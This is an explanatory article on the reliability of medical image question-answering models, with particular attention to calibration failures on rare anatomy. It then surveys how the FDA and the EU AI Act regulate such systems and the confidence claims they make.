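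Good calibration can also hide failures on rare cases. Suppose one person in 500 has a horseshoe kidney and everyone else has two kidneys. A model that always answers "two" when asked how many kidneys there are, with 99.8% confidence, is perfectly calibrated because it is right for 499 people in 500. But it is wrong about every patient with a horseshoe kidney, and a confidence threshold of 0.99 would let all those wrong answers through. Only a separate test on such patients would reveal the failure.

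The models also rarely indicated that they were having difficulty. When Mayer and colleagues let leading models answer "Unsure", the models gave that answer for 3.1% of the typical images and 2.5% of the unusual ones.

The test covers basic perception, not diagnosis, and a few of its questions rest on a handful of images. In a small follow-up on clinical decisions, three models did better on unusual anatomy than on typical anatomy, mostly because they tended to choose the cautious option, which was right for the unusual cases. The 25 models tested did not include the newest closed models of late 2026, which may score higher.

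### What developers permit

The two medical models that appear most often in this field, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, are not ready for patient care as released, even if they score well on Slake. Microsoft limits LLaVA-Med to research in its model card and excludes clinical care and clinical decision-making. Google allows developers to build products on MedGemma but requires them to validate and adapt the model first. It also states in the model card that MedGemma's outputs are not meant to directly inform diagnosis or treatment.

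### How the United States regulates these systems

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software according to its function. An expert quoted in AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* says software that analyses images directly is still a regulated medical device under the agency's updated guidance on decision support. This category includes a VQA system that reads a patient's scan for a doctor. The expert thinks the update could matter more for software that summarises findings a radiologist has already made.

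The FDA has long reviewed AI that performs narrower tasks. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* counts 1,430 AI devices cleared since 1995, of which 1,094 are radiology devices. Many devices go through the 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

The FDA has authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that use generative AI, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive after the agency published a discussion paper on generative AI-enabled devices in August 2026.

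Two products show how much this statement depends on the definition of generative AI. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (Innolitics, 2026), published by a consultancy that helps companies seek clearance, describes UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. In UpDoc, a language model talks with the patient, while a fixed protocol determines the medical content. The blog Discoveries in Health Policy (2026) describes cleared breast-ultrasound software that also writes findings and impressions for the report. Such products may use specialised components to analyse the image and then add the text, rather than a general model that looks at the image and writes freely.

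The FDA can clear software built on a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. In September 2026, it cleared DeepHealth's chest X-ray software, which is based on such a model. According to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026), the software detects suspected abnormalities and shows where they are. The FDA can check that output against a list of findings, which is much harder to do with free text.

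Several drafting tools have a breakthrough designation, which gives a company more regular contact with the FDA and priority in review but doesn't permit it to sell the product. Cognita received one in March 2026, Aidoc announced one in June for a tool that describes four life-threatening findings on chest X-rays, and Harrison.ai announced one in November. According to Harrison.ai, only 16% of designated devices have received marketing authorization, and its drafting software remains investigational.

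Palmer reports that radiology practices already use some of these tools in research studies approved by an ethics board. A hospital that wants to try a VQA system on patients would probably have to run a similar study.

### What the FDA is considering

The discussion paper proposes judging a generative device by how far it directs or takes action and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. A VQA system is hard to classify this way because its users choose the questions. A user might only want information, such as which organ an image shows, or might ask whether a patient needs a chest tube, where the answer could lead directly to a procedure. The developer would have to restrict the questions or provide evidence for the riskiest ones it allows.

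The number of possible questions also makes testing difficult. Palmer describes the same problem for drafting tools, which can report thousands of findings, too many to validate one by one. The FDA has proposed an approach based on how medicine assesses doctors, whose exams also don't cover every possible case. As Innolitics describes it, a developer would first run benchmark tests of the finished product. It would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, such as a silent trial, in which the software runs on real cases but doctors don't see its output. Only some devices would need a prospective study.

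The FDA would test the product as users receive it, rather than the foundation model alone. This fits the evidence that confidence can change greatly with the prompt and the method. It also creates a problem when another company supplies the model and may update it without the device maker's involvement. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency asks how device makers could detect and respond to such updates.

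The most contested idea is to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy whose clients would save money under this approach, strongly supports it. The firm argues that a study before launch tests only one version of the model, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that FDA guidance already allows a similar exchange for some devices, but that the agency has been reluctant to make it.

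Monitoring does not protect patients well against rare errors. If clinicians checked 100 answers about kidneys each month, they would see a horseshoe kidney about once every five months. By then the software could have been wrong about many such patients, so tests on rare anatomy need to come before launch.

The FDA has also declined to assume that users will notice when software performs badly. In 2026, it rejected arguments for exempting some radiology AI from 510(k) review, including what AuntMinnie calls a "broad statement of user capabilities in detecting performance issues".

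### Whether any rule requires calibrated confidence

The discussion paper does cover calibration. Innolitics lists ten proposed areas for benchmark tests, one of which covers calibration, uncertainty and deferral to clinicians. In that area, false confidence about contested or outdated information would count as a safety failure. Another area tests whether answers remain stable when a question is repeated or reworded, and a third includes automation bias.

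None of this is a requirement. The FDA states on its page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the paper is not guidance and doesn't set out the evidence the agency will expect from companies. The proposed area also doesn't specify a measure or limit, so a developer wouldn't know whether an ECE of 0.05 was good enough or whether the FDA would consider AUROC.

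The FDA's comment period ended on October 19, 2026, and Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the agency received hundreds of comments. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. Until then, companies have to show that a generative device is safe and effective under the existing system. Covington sees no sign that the FDA plans a separate standard of evidence for generative AI.

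In the European Union, the AI Act classes AI medical devices as high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess them. Among other duties, the Act will require developers of high-risk systems to manage risks, state the system's accuracy in its instructions, and design it so that people can oversee it and remain aware of the danger of relying on it too much. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties, but EU medical-device law already applies. Once the duties take effect, a developer could still meet the accuracy requirement without publishing any calibration figures.
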